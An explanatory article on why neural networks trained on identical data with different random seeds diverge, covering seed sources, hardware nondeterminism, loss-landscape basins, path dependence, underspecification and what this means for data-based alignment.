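# How models trained on identical data with different random seeds come to behave differently

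## Training runs, random seeds and the claim that data determines behaviour

A random seed is a number that fixes the random choices a computer program makes. In the training of neural networks, the programs behind modern image classifiers and chatbots, those choices include the network's starting state and the order in which it goes through its examples. Two networks trained on the same examples with the same code but different seeds can therefore become different models. They can score alike on an ordinary test yet behave differently on inputs unlike anything in the training data. In one well-known case, a hundred copies of BERT, a language model from Google, went through the same further training with different seeds. They scored almost alike on the usual test but differed widely on sentences that reveal whether a model relies on a faulty grammatical rule.

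A common belief about AI systems is that a model's behaviour comes from its training data. Whether differences in behaviour between models trained on identical data refute this depends on what exactly the belief means and on some basic facts about how training works.

### A training run, step by step

A neural network uses a long series of simple arithmetic operations to turn an input, such as an image or text, into an output, such as a label or a guess at the next word. The arrangement of these operations is the network's architecture. The adjustable numbers used in them are the weights, and large language models have billions of them.

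Training usually begins with weights that the program draws at random. The program takes a small group of examples, a batch, runs them through the network and computes a loss, a number that grows as the outputs depart from the right answers. It then works out the gradient, which gives for each weight how steeply the loss rises as that weight rises, and shifts every weight a little in the direction that lowers the loss. In the simplest method, stochastic gradient descent, the update is

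θ(t+1) = θ(t) − η · g(t)

where θ(t) is the full list of weights after t steps, g(t) is the gradient on the current batch, and η is the learning rate, which sets the size of the step. The program repeats this with the next batch, often for hundreds of thousands of steps. One execution of the whole procedure is a run, and it yields one model.

In *MAGIC*, Ilyas and Engstrom (2025) describe nearly all large-scale training as a process that begins from a starting state and, at each step, uses a rule to combine the current state with a batch of data to produce the next state. The state can include more than the weights. For example, with Adam, an optimizer (update method) common in language-model training, it also includes running averages of past gradients. Each gradient depends on the current weights, so the effect of a batch depends on the starting point and on every earlier batch.

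### What the seed sets

Computers produce "random" numbers by a fixed calculation that starts from the seed, so the same seed gives the same sequence. According to *On the Variance of Neural Network Training* (2023), training typically uses these numbers for three things: setting the initial weights, ordering the data, and data augmentation, which means randomly altering training images, for instance by cropping or flipping them. Each can have its own seed. If a researcher keeps the augmentation seed and changes the order seed, the network receives the same altered images in a different order. If the researcher fixes all three seeds, repeated runs produce the same network.

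In practice, two training runs with identical seeds can still produce different results because of the hardware. According to the documentation of PyTorch, a widely used library for training networks, some routines on graphics processors may be nondeterministic unless the user switches on the deterministic settings.

Randomness in training also differs from randomness in use. A chatbot usually picks each word by a weighted random draw, so a single model may answer the same question differently each time. Training with different seeds produces different models, and their answers can differ even when each model always gives its most likely answer.

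### Pretraining, fine-tuning and two kinds of test

Developers train modern language models in stages. In pretraining, the long first stage, the network learns to predict the next word, or piece of a word, in an enormous body of general text. Fine-tuning is shorter and continues from the pretrained weights with narrower data, such as example conversations or pairs of answers with the better one marked.

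*Singular Learning Theory and AI Safety*, a talk from September 2025, describes pretraining and fine-tuning as the same technique applied to different data. In that account, pretraining is next-word prediction on internet text, and instruction or safety fine-tuning is next-word prediction on examples of helpful or harmful conduct. *From Normative Frameworks to Alignment Data* (2026) describes the stages as differing in their learning objective as well as their data. Each description fits some of what developers do, since fine-tuning on example conversations keeps the next-word objective, while training on preferences between answers usually replaces it.

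Pretraining and fine-tuning each have their own random seed. Fine-tuning starts from pretrained weights, so its seed doesn't affect most of the model's initial values. It sets the order of the fine-tuning examples and the initial values of any parts the developer adds to the network. Two runs that differ only in their fine-tuning seed therefore share the same pretraining, and agreement between them is little evidence of what a second pretraining run would have produced.

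To check a model, developers commonly hold back part of the data, train on the rest and measure performance on the held-back part. This is an in-distribution test, because the test examples come from the same source as the training examples. An out-of-distribution test uses a different source. D'Amour and Heller (2021), in *How Underspecification Presents Challenges for Machine Learning*, give several examples, which they call stress tests. A classifier trained on clean photographs may be tested on pixelated or motion-blurred ones, and a system for detecting eye disease may be tested on scans from a type of camera absent from its training data.

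"Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning" notes that standard practice treats models with about the same held-out score as equivalent, even when they reached that score in different ways. It calls a training procedure underspecified when the procedure leaves those differences open. Two models can look interchangeable on held-out data and quite different on a test that probes how they reached their scores, so the choice of test matters a good deal to any claim about what data determines.

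### Betker's claim

The usual statement of the claim that data determines behaviour is James Betker's blog post *The “it” in AI models is the dataset* (June 2023), which he wrote after almost a year of training generative models at OpenAI. He was struck by how similar his runs turned out. The models approximated their datasets very closely, down to incidental regularities such as which photographs people tend to take. He wrote that, with enough weights and training time, pretty much every model trained on the same dataset converges to the same point. In his examples from image generation, large diffusion models, which form a picture by removing noise in stages, produced the same images whether he built them from convolutional networks or from transformers, two quite different architectures. Autoregressive models, which produce a picture piece by piece, also produced the same images.

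He concluded from this that a model's behaviour is "determined by your dataset, nothing else", and not by its architecture, optimizer or hyperparameters (settings a developer chooses before training, such as the learning rate). In his view, names such as ChatGPT or Claude refer to datasets.

The post is a practitioner's observation and gives no measurements. Its evidence comes from generators producing the kind of images they were trained on, which is much closer to an in-distribution test than to a stress test. It doesn't mention seeds, though "nothing else" rules them out as an influence on behaviour. The claim also applies only to models with enough weights and enough training, so a defender could dismiss any pair of diverging runs by saying that the models were too small or stopped too early. That answer is fair only if divergence shrinks as models get larger and train for longer.

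Some writers on AI alignment prefer a weaker claim, that data matters far more than architecture, optimizer or hyperparameters but is not the only thing that matters. A modest effect of the seed would be consistent with this claim but harder to reconcile with Betker's own wording.

### Why alignment researchers care

Alignment is the problem of getting an AI system to try to do what people want. *You Are What You Eat* (Pepin Lehalleur, Hoogland and colleagues, 2025) argues that most current alignment methods work by changing what the model trains on. Fine-tuning on selected examples plainly does this. The paper puts two other methods in the same class: reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model towards answers that people prefer, and constitutional AI, which works from a written list of principles. If data determines behaviour, then alignment is largely a matter of choosing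 good data.

*Alignment in the Age of Synthetic Data* (2024) takes this hope furthest. Synthetic data is text that existing models generate for training new ones. Developers design the process that generates it, so they could in principle control everything a new model trains on. They could leave out dangerous knowledge and examples of bad conduct. They could also write large datasets that show the right values in many circumstances, test how well a model applies those values in new situations, and revise the data accordingly. The post's stated aim is to instil only the chosen values.

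This programme needs data to do more than produce good behaviour on average across runs. Suppose the same carefully written dataset gave the intended values in one run and a passable imitation of them in the next, and both models scored the same on every ordinary test. A developer who audited the data would then learn something about the training procedure but little about the particular model being released. Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues worry about this kind of gap, because two networks can perform equally well on the training set but compute their answers in essentially different ways, and so generalise differently. They do not reject shaping data, but argue that anyone who relies on it needs to understand how data gives rise to structure inside the model and how that structure governs behaviour in new settings.

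### Three readings of the claim

"Data determines behaviour" can mean at least three things, which differ greatly in strength.

- The average reading: data fixes a model's average scores, such as the share of a large test that it gets right.
- The odds reading: data fixes which behaviours can turn up across runs, and how often each does.
- The single-run reading: data fixes what each individual run will do.

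In a hypothetical case, a developer trains twenty models on one dataset, changing only the seed, and all twenty score between 90 and 91 per cent on held-out questions. Given an odd request unlike anything in the training data, fourteen refuse and six comply. These results are consistent with the claim that data determines average behaviour across runs. They may also be consistent with the claim that data determines the odds of each behaviour, if further large sets of runs keep giving refusals about seventy per cent of the time. They contradict the claim that data determines how each individual model behaves, because the models that refused and those that complied were trained on the same data.

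The mathematics of data attribution, the study of how particular training examples affect a model, makes the same division. Let D be a training set, f(D) some measurement on a model trained on D, and p(D) a prediction of that measurement from the data alone. Ilyas and Engstrom split the expected squared error of the prediction, with E for the average over the randomness of training, into two parts (the notation here is simplified):

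E[(p(D) − f(D))²] = (p(D) − E[f(D)])² + E[(f(D) − E[f(D)])²]

The first term on the right is the distance between the prediction and the average over runs. A better method can reduce it to zero. The last term is the variance of the runs around their average, and no method that uses only the data can reduce it. Ilyas and Engstrom call this part fundamentally unattributable to data. When this variance is large, even a perfect account of the dataset predicts an individual model badly.

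They also describe a way to make exact prediction possible. If the researcher fixes the initial weights and the order of the data, the variance term vanishes, and the researcher can ask how this specific model would have turned out on slightly different data. This is a sensible way to trace the influence of an example, but it fails as a defence of the single-run reading because it makes behaviour depend on the data and the seed together.

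The claim that data determines behaviour can be read as a claim about odds, and *Distributional Training Data Attribution* (Mlodozeniec, Reid and colleagues, 2025) is the natural source for that reading. It treats a dataset and training procedure as defining a probability distribution over finished models, with each run being one draw from it. On this view, an example's influence is the change that removing it makes to the distribution. Removal may shift the average result, or it may leave the average nearly unchanged and spread the runs further apart. Data can therefore govern how much runs vary even when it cannot be used to predict the result of any one run.

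The claim that data determines the odds of each behaviour is true almost by definition once the architecture, training method and way of choosing seeds are fixed, because only the dataset can then change those odds. Betker makes a stronger claim, since he expects the same result across architectures and optimizers. Testing it requires varying the architecture and optimizer as well as the seed.

Seed experiments can test the claim that training data determines how each individual model behaves. Two runs on the same data that reliably behave differently are enough to refute it, provided the difference is more than noise in the test. Testing the claim that data determines the odds of each behaviour takes many runs, because frequencies are hard to estimate from a handful of models.

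### Same examples, different order

Whether two runs with different shuffles have the same data depends on whether "data" includes order, and a defender of the single-run reading might say that it does. Data composition here means which examples the training set holds and in what proportions, regardless of order. *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?* (2025) illustrates the difference. Its training set holds 200,000 strings of parentheses, and each model goes through all of them five times, in a new order each time. The "shuffle seed" sets those five orders. Two models with different shuffle seeds therefore train on the same million items, counting repeats, but in different orders.

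The distinction between a dataset's composition and its order matters because people who say data determines behaviour almost always mean composition. Developers choose the composition when they select the sources of a corpus and the rules for filtering, deduplicating and mixing them, but they commonly leave the order within the mix to the shuffle. Counting every shuffle as a new dataset would make the claim easier to defend but remove its practical use, since no one could then infer a model's behaviour from a description of what went into the corpus. Even then, data would not fully determine behaviour, because the initial weights would still differ.

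A developer may choose the order of the training data deliberately, as in a curriculum that runs from easy material to hard. Even when the order is random, someone chose to shuffle the data and someone chose which of the resulting models to release. *Between Randomness and Arbitrariness* (2024) warns that the randomness of machine learning can become a scapegoat that draws attention away from the people who should be held accountable for a harm.

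In real projects, changing what a corpus contains can easily change the order of its documents too. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) trained language models of 6.9 billion weights on corpora with different amounts of text about AI systems and their behaviour, to find out whether such text makes a model better or worse aligned. Adding documents also reshuffled the rest, and the team mentions the new order as a possible cause of fluctuations in the models' general abilities. When they compared documents spread throughout training with documents placed only near the end, the amount also differed, at about 5.5 billion tokens (words or pieces of words) in the first case and about 500 million in the second. Each full run took roughly 20,000 hours of computation on Nvidia's H100 chips, so the team could not repeat the runs with several seeds. Instead, they tested the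 models with varied prompt wordings and cited research suggesting that language model training is surprisingly stable across seeds. Varying the prompts shows how steady one model's answers are, but cannot show how a second model trained on the same corpus would have behaved.

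## How a different seed leads to a different model

A seed affects a training run wherever the program draws a random number, and some variation arises even without a random draw. Most of these differences between runs are very small, but training can magnify them until the finished models give different answers.

### Where the randomness comes from

A seed can fix four sources of randomness in training: the initial weights, the order of the examples, data augmentation and, in many networks, dropout. At each training step, dropout sets a random selection of the network's internal outputs to zero so that the network cannot depend too heavily on any one of them.

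Variation from the hardware's arithmetic is harder to control. Computers keep a limited number of digits and round after each operation, so the order in which numbers are added can change the result. In the common 32-bit format, 100,000,000 + 1 rounds to 100,000,000, and subtracting 100,000,000 then gives 0. Subtracting first and then adding 1 gives 1. A graphics processor (GPU) splits long sums among many parallel threads, and the order in which it adds up their results varies between runs, as *Randomness in Neural Network Training* (Zhuang, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) explains. *Nondeterminism and Instability in Neural Network Optimization* (Summers and Dinneen, 2021) reports a measured difference of 0.003% from this effect in a single operation.

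Deterministic routines remove this variation but make training slower. For ten common image networks, Zhuang and colleagues found that these routines increased GPU time by between 1% and 111%, depending on the network and the processor. Even on deterministic hardware, the order of the data can affect the result. The team trained small networks on Google's TPU chips, which are designed to run deterministically, with all 50,000 training images in a single batch. The order of the images inside that batch should make no difference mathematically, but runs with different orders ended with different predictions because the order changed the rounding.

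Less obvious factors can also change the result when the seed is fixed. *Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism* (2024) reports that PyTorch's random-integer function, given the same seed, produced identical output on five models of GPU only up to 40,960 numbers. At 40,961, the output of an older GPU differed from the rest. *On the Design Space of Discrete Diffusion Online Adaptation for Molecular Optimization* (2026) lists other factors from a molecule-design project. Background processes can deliver batches in a different order, and a run with a time limit completes fewer passes over the data on a busy machine. The same seed therefore guarantees the same model only if the software, hardware and settings are also the same.

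### How a small difference grows

A model with a single weight w is enough to show the mechanism. Let the loss be

L(w) = (w² − 1)² / 4

This loss is zero at w = +1 and at w = −1, with a hump between them at w = 0. Its gradient is w³ − w, so with a learning rate of 0.1 each step of gradient descent gives

w(t+1) = w(t) − 0.1 · (w(t)³ − w(t)) = 1.1 · w(t) − 0.1 · w(t)³

One run starts at w = +0.000001 and another at w = −0.000001. While w is small, the cubed term is negligible and each step multiplies w by about 1.1, so the gap between the runs doubles roughly every seven steps.

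| Step | First run | Second run |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | +0.000001 | −0.000001 |
| 50 | +0.00012 | −0.00012 |
| 100 | +0.014 | −0.014 |
| 140 | +0.54 | −0.54 |
| 160 | +0.98 | −0.98 |

For the first hundred steps, the loss of both runs stays at about 0.25, and then both fall to zero. The loss depends only on w², so the training objective doesn't favor either end point. A difference of two millionths at the start determines which one each run reaches.

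The later a disturbance comes, the larger it must be to change which solution the run reaches. At the start, a push of just over a millionth is enough to move the first run's weight across zero, which sends it to the other solution. After 50 steps, the push must be more than a hundred times as large. Once the weight passes about 0.58, small gaps between neighbouring runs begin to shrink, and close to +1 each step removes about a fifth of the gap.

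Real networks have far more weights and a much more complicated loss, but they can be just as sensitive. Summers and Dinneen trained a 14-layer image classifier on CIFAR-10, a set of small pictures in ten classes, with every source of variation fixed. They then repeated the run after changing one weight in the first layer by the smallest amount the 32-bit format allows, for example from −0.0066514308 to −0.0066514313. The two runs differed in accuracy by 0.18 percentage points after one epoch (one pass through the training set), 2.33 points after two, and 10.42 points after three. Both finished at about 90% accuracy.

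Like most pairs trained with different seeds, the two models ended up with similar scores but made different mistakes. To measure this effect, Summers and Dinneen trained 100 models for each source of randomness, varying that source and holding the others constant.

| What differed between runs | Standard deviation of accuracy (points) | Disagreement between two models |
|---|---|---|
| Initial weights | 0.23 | 10.7% |
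| Order of examples | 0.25 | 10.6% |
| Data augmentation | 0.23 | 10.7% |
| GPU arithmetic | 0.22 | 10.5% |
| All of these | 0.26 | 10.7% |
| One weight, by the smallest step | 0.21 | 10.6% |

Disagreement is the share of test images on which two models give different answers. Two models can disagree only where at least one of them is wrong. Each is wrong on about 10% of the images, so they can disagree on at most about 20%. A disagreement of 10.7% means a substantial share of their errors fall on different images.

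The rows are surprisingly alike. If each source contributed its own share, all of them together should produce much more variation than any one. Summers and Dinneen attribute the pattern to the instability of training itself. They argue that any change to the weights sets off the same process of divergence, and that the size of the change hardly affects how far apart the runs end up. They checked this explanation with a linear model, which has no intermediate layers, and the one-weight change altered none of its predictions. With a single fully connected intermediate layer, disagreement rose to 23.4%.

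The result also held for a small language model and for a classifier trained on ImageNet, a much larger image collection. Changing one weight produced 17.7% disagreement for the language model, against 17.4% for all sources together, and 20.6% for the classifier, against 20.7%. The result held less well for handwritten digits, an easy task on which the models were over 99% accurate. There, changing one weight produced 0.30% disagreement, about half as much as all sources together.

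Runs take time to diverge fully. *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with respect to Test Sets* compares sources of randomness after one epoch and after full training, with 4,000 runs for each comparison. After one epoch, varying a single source produced 25 to 40% less variance than varying three, but by the end of full training it produced as much.

Zhuang and colleagues found much the same in a larger network, the 50-layer ResNet-50, trained on ImageNet. Runs that differed only through hardware and software disagreed on 14.68% of test images, and runs that differed only through their seeds disagreed on 14.89%. The standard deviation of overall accuracy was at most 0.10 percentage points. Results for particular groups can vary more than overall results, and the variation seems to be greatest where training data is scarce. In a collection of celebrity photographs, men with the attribute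 the models had to detect made up just 0.8% of the training data. The rate at which the models missed the attribute in men varied 4.6 times as much between runs as the rate for the whole collection.

The effects of the different sources of randomness don't simply add together, so a large effect from one doesn't mean the others are small. In *Non-Determinism in TensorFlow ResNets*, Morin and Willetts (2020) held the initial weights and the batches constant and attributed most of the variation between their runs to the GPU, with a ratio of standard deviations above 80% for the test loss. Evidence from Summers and Dinneen suggests that the initial weights might have accounted for just as large a share in an experiment that isolated them.

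Not all studies find that the sources of randomness matter equally. In *Writing an LLM from scratch, part 32i*, Thomas (2026) trained seven extra copies of a small language model and found that the initial weights mattered quite a lot and the randomness of the training loop very little. Seven runs is a small sample, and he was studying small differences in loss. Because loss is an average, two models can have nearly the same loss yet differ in many individual predictions.

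### When a run becomes committed

In the one-weight example a run is free to go either way only near the start. Frankle, Dziugaite and colleagues (2019), in *Linear Mode Connectivity and the Lottery Ticket Hypothesis*, devised a way to look for such a point in real networks. They trained a network for k steps, made two copies, and trained each copy to the end with a different order of examples and different augmentation. They then moved in a straight line from the weights of one finished copy, W₁, to those of the other, W₂, and measured the error E along the way. The height of the barrier between them is

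max over α of E(αW₁ + (1 − α)W₂) − [E(W₁) + E(W₂)] / 2

where α runs from 0 to 1. If the barrier is close to zero, the two copies lie in the same low-lying region of the loss, often called a basin. The team counted anything under 2 percentage points as close enough.

When the team copied the networks at the very start (k = 0), all but the smallest had high barriers, and the error halfway along the line between two copies rose to the level of random guessing. The barrier disappeared when the team made the copies later, after 3% and 1.5% of training for two networks on CIFAR-10 and after 20% and 16% for two larger networks on ImageNet. Later copies also have less training left in which to drift apart, which could have produced the same pattern, so the team repeated the CIFAR-10 tests with full-length training after each copy. The results were indistinguishable.

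Frankle and colleagues gave the copies different random choices for the rest of the run. *The Butterfly Effect* (Kwok, Altıntaş and colleagues, 2025) studies the effect of a single disturbance. The team also made two copies at a chosen point in training, but they changed the weights of one copy slightly and then trained both with exactly the same batches, augmentation and arithmetic. In a 20-layer network on CIFAR-10, changing one weight at the start was enough to produce a barrier between the copies at the end. The same small disturbances had much less effect when applied only 0.5% of the way through training. Halfway through, only very large disturbances, about 10% of the scale of the initial weights, produced any barrier.

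Two networks with a barrier between them may still behave the same way. Reordering the units within a layer doesn't change the output, so both networks might have learned the same solution with their units in a different order. To test this, the team used an algorithm to match the units of the two networks and measured the barriers again. The barriers didn't shrink, and the networks' internal responses to the same images also differed. A better matching algorithm might still find a correspondence, but the team considers this unlikely.

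They also tested whether the distance between two networks' weights grows exponentially, and found that it doesn't. The one-weight example, where the distance at first grows by a steady 10% a step, shows how a negligible difference can decide between two solutions, but it is not a model of how real networks drift apart. Using a wider, shallower network and increasing the learning rate more slowly at the start of training both reduced the sensitivity to small differences, but even together they did not remove it.

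One result from Summers and Dinneen seems to contradict this picture of early commitment. They trained models identically for the first 50 of 500 epochs and introduced randomness only after that. The final accuracies varied nearly as much as if the runs had differed from the start, and the variation declined only gradually as they introduced randomness later. The most likely explanation is that the two kinds of experiment measure different things. Kwok and colleagues point out that networks in the same basin can still give different answers on individual examples. A run may be committed to a basin after 3% of training while much of its behaviour can still change. How much a shared basin indicates about behaviour probably depends on the task. In some fine-tuned text classifiers, models in different basins generalise by different strategies.

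### Initial weights and example order in fine-tuning

In a typical classifier fine-tuned from BERT, only a small new output layer starts with random weights, so one might expect the order of the examples to matter much more than those weights.

In *Fine-Tuning Pretrained Language Models* (2020), Dodge and colleagues varied the initial weights and the order of the data separately. According to *All Roads Lead to Rome?* (Ren, Guo and colleagues, 2023), they found that changing only the fine-tuning seed produced substantial gaps in performance, and that the two factors contributed equally to the variance. Randomly initialising a small fraction of the weights therefore caused as much variation as reordering all the examples. This fits the idea that the instability of training matters more than the size of the disturbance, but doesn't prove it.

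Kwok and colleagues found pretrained networks to be orders of magnitude more stable than randomly initialized ones. More pretraining consistently improved stability in their small image models, but not in language models. When they fine-tuned a BERT model from versions saved after 20,000, 200,000 and 2 million steps of pretraining, the version with the most pretraining had the largest barriers on two of the five language tasks. OLMo, an openly available language model, could also become less stable with longer pretraining when they fine-tuned it on mathematics problems. They suspect that a model can fit its pretraining data so closely that it becomes brittle, but they did not test this explanation.

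### Whether networks forget where they started

*Do Deep Networks Forget Initialization?* (Das, Beneventano and colleagues, 2026) seems at first to conclude that the initial weights have no lasting effect, even though one weight can redirect a run. The researchers trained image classifiers on CIFAR-10, multiplying the usual random initial weights by a scale σ between 0.1 and 2.5, with ten seeds at each setting. They averaged the test accuracy over the seeds for each σ and defined "memory" as the highest average minus the lowest.

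With plain stochastic gradient descent at a low learning rate, the scale of the initial weights had a large effect on the trained network. In a nine-layer network, average test accuracy fell from 85.0% at the smallest scale to 58.6% at the largest, even though every setting fitted more than 99.5% of the training examples. Extending training from 300 to 5,000 epochs changed almost nothing. The Adam optimizer reduced the spread in accuracy to 4.3 points. A well-tuned standard recipe reduced it to 0.0 and gave the best accuracy in the study, 94.2%. That recipe combined a higher learning rate, momentum (which carries part of each update over into the next), data augmentation and weight decay (which steadily shrinks the weights).

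Das and colleagues argue that the number of epochs is the wrong measure of how far this process has progressed. For weight decay, they instead track the decay strength multiplied by the sum of the learning rates over all steps. In one set of runs, the spread was 17.4 points when this quantity was about 0.94 and below one point when it was about 4.7. They present such formulas as a way to organise their results, and give proofs only for much simpler linear networks.

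Runs with different seeds can still disagree. The measure averages accuracy over seeds before comparing scales of the initial weights, so it captures only whether the scale affects average accuracy. The spread can be zero even when any two models disagree 10% of the time. The standard recipe makes average accuracy less dependent on how training starts, but the outcome of a single run can remain as sensitive as before.

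### The dispute over path dependence

AI alignment researchers have disagreed about how much the course of training affects the final model. Vivek Hebbar and Evan Hubinger discussed this question in posts in 2022, using the term "path dependence". If path dependence is high, chance events during training determine which of several solutions a run reaches, and what a network learns early can limit what it learns later. If it is low, the outcome depends mostly on the data and the inductive bias (the tendency of the architecture and training method to favor some solutions over others).

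Mingard and colleagues (2021) provide the main evidence for low path dependence. They found that the probability that training ends at a particular function is close to a Bayesian posterior, a quantity that makes no reference to the course of training. A function here is a complete set of answers to all possible inputs, so two networks that always answer alike count as one function. Let P(f) be the probability that a network with random weights computes f. For a training set S that the network must fit exactly, the posterior is

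P(f | S) = P(f) / (sum of P(g) over all functions g that fit S)

if f fits S, and zero otherwise. In principle one could sample from it without any training, by drawing random weights again and again and keeping the draws that happen to fit the data. As Das and colleagues note, work in this tradition holds that random networks strongly favour some functions, often simple ones, before they have seen any data.

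High path dependence predicts that different seeds will often give models that generalise differently, and that deliberately changing early training can shift the results. The posterior view also allows seeds to disagree, so a pair of diverging runs doesn't refute either view. Under the posterior view, how often seeds disagree depends on how concentrated the posterior is. Suppose only two functions fit the data, with prior probabilities of 0.0006 and 0.0004. Their posterior probabilities are then 60% and 40%, and over many seeds the runs should split in about that proportion. If the prior probabilities were 0.000999 and 0.000001, about 999 runs in 1,000 would agree.

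Both views hold in the one-weight example. If the starting weight is drawn from a distribution symmetric about zero, half of all runs end at +1 and half at −1, which matches the posterior. The sign of the starting weight determines which of the two values a given run reaches.

The views make different predictions when the number of starting points that lead to a solution is out of proportion to the number of random networks that already express it. For example, a similar loss could still have its two solutions at +1 and −1 but have its hump at 0.5, with starting weights drawn from a standard normal distribution. Random draws land near +1 and near −1 equally often, so if the two solutions are equally wide, the posterior is still split evenly between them. But with small enough steps, the runs that start below 0.5, about 69% of the total, all move to −1. Mingard and colleagues' finding implies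 that such mismatches were modest in the networks they examined.

The results from Das and colleagues count against the strongest form of the posterior view, which holds that the bias of random networks toward certain functions is enough to explain how trained networks generalise. Changing the scale of the initial weights changes that bias, but under the standard training recipe it did not affect average accuracy. They conclude that the bias toward good solutions comes mainly from the training method. However, they compared accuracies, not how often runs reached each function. A more direct test would keep the data and the distribution of initial weights fixed, change only the early course of training, and check over many seeds whether the proportions of the different solutions change.

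## What the training data leaves undecided

The dispute over path dependence arises only because more than one solution usually fits the training data. *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller and colleagues, 2020) examines what happens when a training procedure has no way to choose the right solution, using systems that process photographs, medical images, text and hospital records.

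They define the condition through the expected loss of a model f on the training distribution P:

R(f) = E[ℓ(f(X), Y)], with (X, Y) drawn from P

Here X is an input, Y is the right answer and ℓ is the loss on a single example. A pipeline is underspecified if it could return many models with similar, near-optimal values of R. This is harmless as long as those models also behave alike on other distributions. When they don't, the pipeline may return a model that does poorly on those distributions, even though it could have returned a better one with a similar value of R.

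D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2022), in the journal version published under the same title, define a pipeline as the full procedure for training and validating a model. Underspecification is therefore a property of the whole pipeline, not just the dataset. A developer who adds a stress test and rejects the models that fail it changes the pipeline but not the training data. D'Amour and Heller describe underspecification more informally as a gap between the requirements developers have in mind and those the pipeline enforces.

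### Two features that always agree

A spam filter with two weights is enough to show how this works. Let x₁ be 1 if an email contains a suspicious link and 0 if not, and let x₂ be 1 if the sender is unknown. The model's answer is

f(x₁, x₂) = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂

and the target is 1 for spam and 0 for everything else. Suppose that every spam email in the training set has both features and every other email has neither. The loss on a spam email is then (w₁ + w₂ − 1)² / 2, and the loss on the other emails is always zero. Any pair of weights that adds up to 1 fits the data perfectly.

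The gradient is w₁ + w₂ − 1 for both weights, so each step of gradient descent adds the same amount to both, and the difference w₁ − w₂ never changes. Two runs with different starting weights and a learning rate of 0.1 go as follows.

| Steps on spam emails | Run A (w₁, w₂) | Run B (w₁, w₂) | Loss in both runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | (0.30, −0.50) | (−0.40, 0.20) | 0.72 |
| 1 | (0.42, −0.38) | (−0.28, 0.32) | 0.46 |
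| 5 | (0.70, −0.10) | (0.00, 0.60) | 0.08 |
| 20 | (0.89, 0.09) | (0.19, 0.79) | 0.0001 |
| End | (0.90, 0.10) | (0.20, 0.80) | 0 |

The starting weights in both runs add up to −0.2, so the loss is the same at every step. Both finished models output 1 for an email with both features. For an email with a suspicious link from a known sender, input (1, 0), run A's model outputs 0.9 and run B's outputs 0.2. With a cut-off at 0.5, run A's model blocks the email and run B's lets it through. Testing on held-out emails from the same source would never reveal this difference, because the two features have the same value in those emails too.

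If d is the starting value of w₁ − w₂, the answer of a fully trained model is

f(x₁, x₂) = (x₁ + x₂)/2 + d(x₁ − x₂)/2

The first term is the same for every run, and the second depends on the starting weights. The second term is zero whenever the features agree, so the seed has no effect on an ordinary test. Shuffling the examples makes no difference here because every example moves both weights equally. This model also doesn't magnify small differences, unlike the runs that diverged after a tiny change to one weight. The gap between A and B exists from the start, and training never removes it.

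If every run starts with both weights at zero, d is zero and every run ends at (0.5, 0.5). The data still allows infinitely many solutions, but the runs no longer differ. Among the weights that fit, gradient descent from zero finds the pair with the smallest sum of squares, which is an inductive bias of the method. Weight decay would have a similar effect from any starting point, because it gradually shrinks d.

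Runs that agree can still be wrong. If suspicious links are the true sign of spam, the correct output for (1, 0) is 1, but every run now outputs 0.5. An ordinary network also can't start with all its weights at zero, because units that start out identical receive identical updates and never learn different things.

D'Amour and colleagues analyse a network in which the first layer has fixed random weights and only the second layer trains from zero. In the mathematical limit of a very large network and dataset, two such networks with different random first layers have indistinguishable error on the training distribution. However, a small shift in the inputs, chosen to exploit one network's weaknesses, roughly triples that network's error and barely affects the other's. This result proves that such differences exist, but because the shift is adversarial, it gives little evidence of how often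 ordinary inputs would expose them.

More data would make the runs agree only if it included emails on which the features disagree, and even then agreement might take a long time. Suppose one spam email in a thousand has a suspicious link but a known sender. Only (1, 0) now fits all the data, so all runs will agree given enough steps. If each step uses the whole set of spam emails, both models output about 0.99 on the common kind after 20 steps, but the gap between their outputs on the rare kind takes about 14,000 steps to halve. Betker's claim applies to models with enough training time, and in a case like this "enough" can be hundreds of times longer than one would guess from the loss curve.

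### When every run learns the same wrong rule

A model can also fail outside its training distribution when the training data determines a single best fit. Suppose that in the training emails an unknown sender identifies spam perfectly, while a suspicious link does so only nine times in ten. The best fit is then (0, 1), and every run reaches it from any starting point. If spammers later take over the accounts of known senders, every copy of the filter will let their emails through.

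D'Amour and colleagues call this a structural failure. They cite a skin-cancer classifier that Winkler and colleagues studied in 2019, which relied heavily on the ink marks surgeons draw around suspicious spots. The marks reflect a doctor's judgement, which may rest on information that isn't in the photograph, so a model that didn't use them would score worse on the training distribution whatever the seed. In an underspecified pipeline, by contrast, a model that follows the intended rule can score as well as one that doesn't.

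The two explanations predict different results when a developer repeats a run. Identically trained models should share the same defects if the data forces every good model to use the wrong rule, but their defects may differ if the data leaves the rule open. D'Amour and colleagues based their experiments on this difference. They trained a set of models with small changes, such as a new seed, confirmed that the models scored nearly the same on ordinary tests, and then measured how much their stress test results differed.

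### An epidemic and a genetic score

Their simplest experiment has no neural network in it. A standard model of an epidemic divides a population of N people into S who can still catch the disease, I who are infected and R who have recovered:

dS/dt = −βSI/N

dI/dt = βSI/N − I/D

dR/dt = I/D

The parameter β is the transmission rate, and D is the average time a person stays infectious. Early on, nearly everyone can still catch the disease, so S/N is close to 1 and infections grow exponentially at the rate β − 1/D. Early case counts therefore determine only the value of β − 1/D.

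For example, β = 0.5 per day with D = 4 days gives a growth rate of 0.25 per day, and so does β = 0.35 with D = 10. The early curves are the same, but infections peak at about 15% of the population in the first case and about 36% in the second. D'Amour and colleagues generated data from the model itself, so the equations were exactly right, and fitted both parameters to the early part of the curve by gradient descent. Two of their fitted solutions matched those observations identically but predicted peaks orders of magnitude apart. The forecast depended on the starting value of D.

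Drawing the starting values from a different distribution also changed the distribution of forecasts. The case counts therefore determine the probability of each forecast only once someone has chosen how to draw the starting values, and they provide no basis for that choice.

The closest real counterpart to the spam filter is a polygenic risk score, a linear model that predicts a trait from a person's genetic variants. Some variants occur together so regularly that it is hard to determine from the data which of them matters, so researchers usually group them and keep one from each group. D'Amour and colleagues built 1,000 scores for pressure inside the eye, each using a different choice of variants from the groups, from the records of mostly British participants in the UK Biobank. All 1,000 performed about equally well on held-out British participants. Performance varied far more on participants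 the team classed as non-British, and the rank correlation between performance on the two groups was only 0.135. (A rank correlation is 1 if two measures put the models in the same order and about 0 if the orders are unrelated.) The models differed in their input features rather than their seeds, so the experiment shows what the data left undecided but not how much retraining with a new seed would change a model.

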